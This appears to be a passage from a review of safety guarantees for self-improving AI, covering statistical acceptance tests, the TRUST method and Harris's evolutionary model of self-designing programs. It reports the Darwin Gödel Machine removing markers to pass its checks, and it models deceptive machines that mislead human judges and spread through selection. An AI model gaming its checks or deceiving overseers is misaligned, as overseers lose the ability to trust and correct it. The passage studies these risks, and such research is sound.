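The test needs far fewer trials than the 3 × 10¹¹ needed to show that a billion changes are safe, because it only checks whether a candidate is better on average. An upgrade that ships 5 per cent more orders on time, but has a one in a billion chance each day of locking the doors forever, would pass easily. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not limit catastrophic losses. The method keeps a system from gradually getting worse by its own measure, but designers who worry about rare violations still need other evidence.

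In a simulation with 2,000 runs, the system chose settings for a program that calculates integrals. When it adopted any candidate that passed a quick screening, 76.5 per cent of the runs included at least one change that was not an improvement. With the error budget, none did, and the final success rate rose from 75.8 to 77.7 per cent, but the system needed about nine times as many comparisons. A fixed error limit of 5 per cent for each test worked equally well with fewer comparisons. In other simulations, between 3 and 4 per cent of runs contained errors with the fixed limit, compared with about 0.2 per cent with the budget. But almost all the errors the budget prevented were changes that made no difference, and it also rejected some useful changes, so the final results were slightly worse.

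Wu and colleagues also used the method to train an image classifier. The system accepted one change, which raised accuracy by 12 percentage points. It rejected the next, which had looked slightly better during development but showed no gain in the test. Two decisions are too few to estimate how often the method fails in practice. Wu and colleagues now treat their earlier training experiments as exploratory.

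The guarantee requires a part of the system that the changes cannot alter. Wu and colleagues put the evaluator, the test data, the test itself and the record of the budget in a "protected verification layer". In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the version that removed the markers shows why this layer is necessary. The risk that the layer fails at some point over a billion changes is a shared risk, which the budget does not cover.

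A fixed budget can also end improvement. Suppose no test result is more than 1,000 times as likely for a good change as for a useless one. Even a good change then passes a test with probability at most 1,000 × α. With a total budget of 5 per cent, the system will accept at most 50 changes on average over its lifetime. Designers can avoid this limit by collecting more evidence for later tests, which takes more resources, or by renewing the budget, which gives up the original guarantee.

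*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) loosens the requirement so that the system can continue to improve. Its method, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted changes that are bad, so the next test can be less strict after each accepted change. In experiments with two language models, an average of 46 per cent of the changes accepted by a simple rule (keep whatever scores higher) were harmful or useless, compared with 2.8 per cent for TRUST.

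Keeping the share of bad changes low is sensible when the system can make up for a bad change later, but it does not suit violations. If 1 per cent of a billion accepted changes are bad, that is 10 million bad changes. TRUST also tolerates small losses. With a tolerance of half a percentage point, 40 changes in a row could together lose nearly 20 points without any of them counting as bad. According to Wu and colleagues, researchers who study updates to medical software call this kind of decline "bio-creep".

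### Selection among many successors

The formula for accumulated risk describes a single line of successors, but an agent may have many lines, and some will spread faster than others. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models this case. In the model, each program designs possible successors, and people decide how much computing power its descendants get. Harris calls this amount the program's fitness.

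Fitness need not rise from one generation to the next. In the simplest case, each program designs one successor that is slightly less fit than itself. Harris shows that a program's long-term success depends on how well its descendants do, and that a program with high fitness may still have descendants that do poorly. Some builders of self-improving programs already take this into account. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor of the Darwin Gödel Machine, guides its search by how productive whole families of versions are.

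Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable value under two conditions. Fitness must have an upper limit, and each program must have at least some fixed probability η of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and only ever copies itself. For example, if η is 0.1 and the highest fitness is 2, the locked copies of the best program double in each generation. The unlocked programs can grow by a factor of at most 1.8, because a tenth of their successors become locked. After 50 generations, the ratio of locked copies to unlocked programs has grown by a factor of at least 190.

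Locking is also a simple way to stop risk from accumulating, since a locked copy makes no further changes to its design. But it is no use to designers who intended the warehouse machine to keep improving as it gets more processors.

Selection can also spread a violation that starts in very few copies. Suppose residents talk to the warehouse machines to decide which ones to copy, and 1 per cent of the machines mislead the residents, which raises those machines' fitness from 1 to 1.1. If successors inherit this trait, more than half of the machines will have it after 50 generations, and over 99 per cent after 100. Harris proves more generally that if fitness is the sum of a contribution from ability and a contribution from deception, and programs pass on the two traits independently, then both contributions approach their highest reachable values under the same conditions as before.

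Harris therefore suggests basing fitness on objective tests instead of human judgment. This would remove the advantage of deceiving judges, but he acknowledges that programs could still exploit the tests, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did when it removed the markers. His model is also very simple. Its programs do not communicate, combine their code or adapt to what people do, and real ones might do all three.

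High average fitness does not rule out a catastrophe. Harris considers the case in which a single bad program can do unlimited harm. The expected outcome can then be disastrous even if nearly all the programs have close to the highest possible fitness. If a million copies are running and one in 100,000 has lost its design intention, there are ten such machines.
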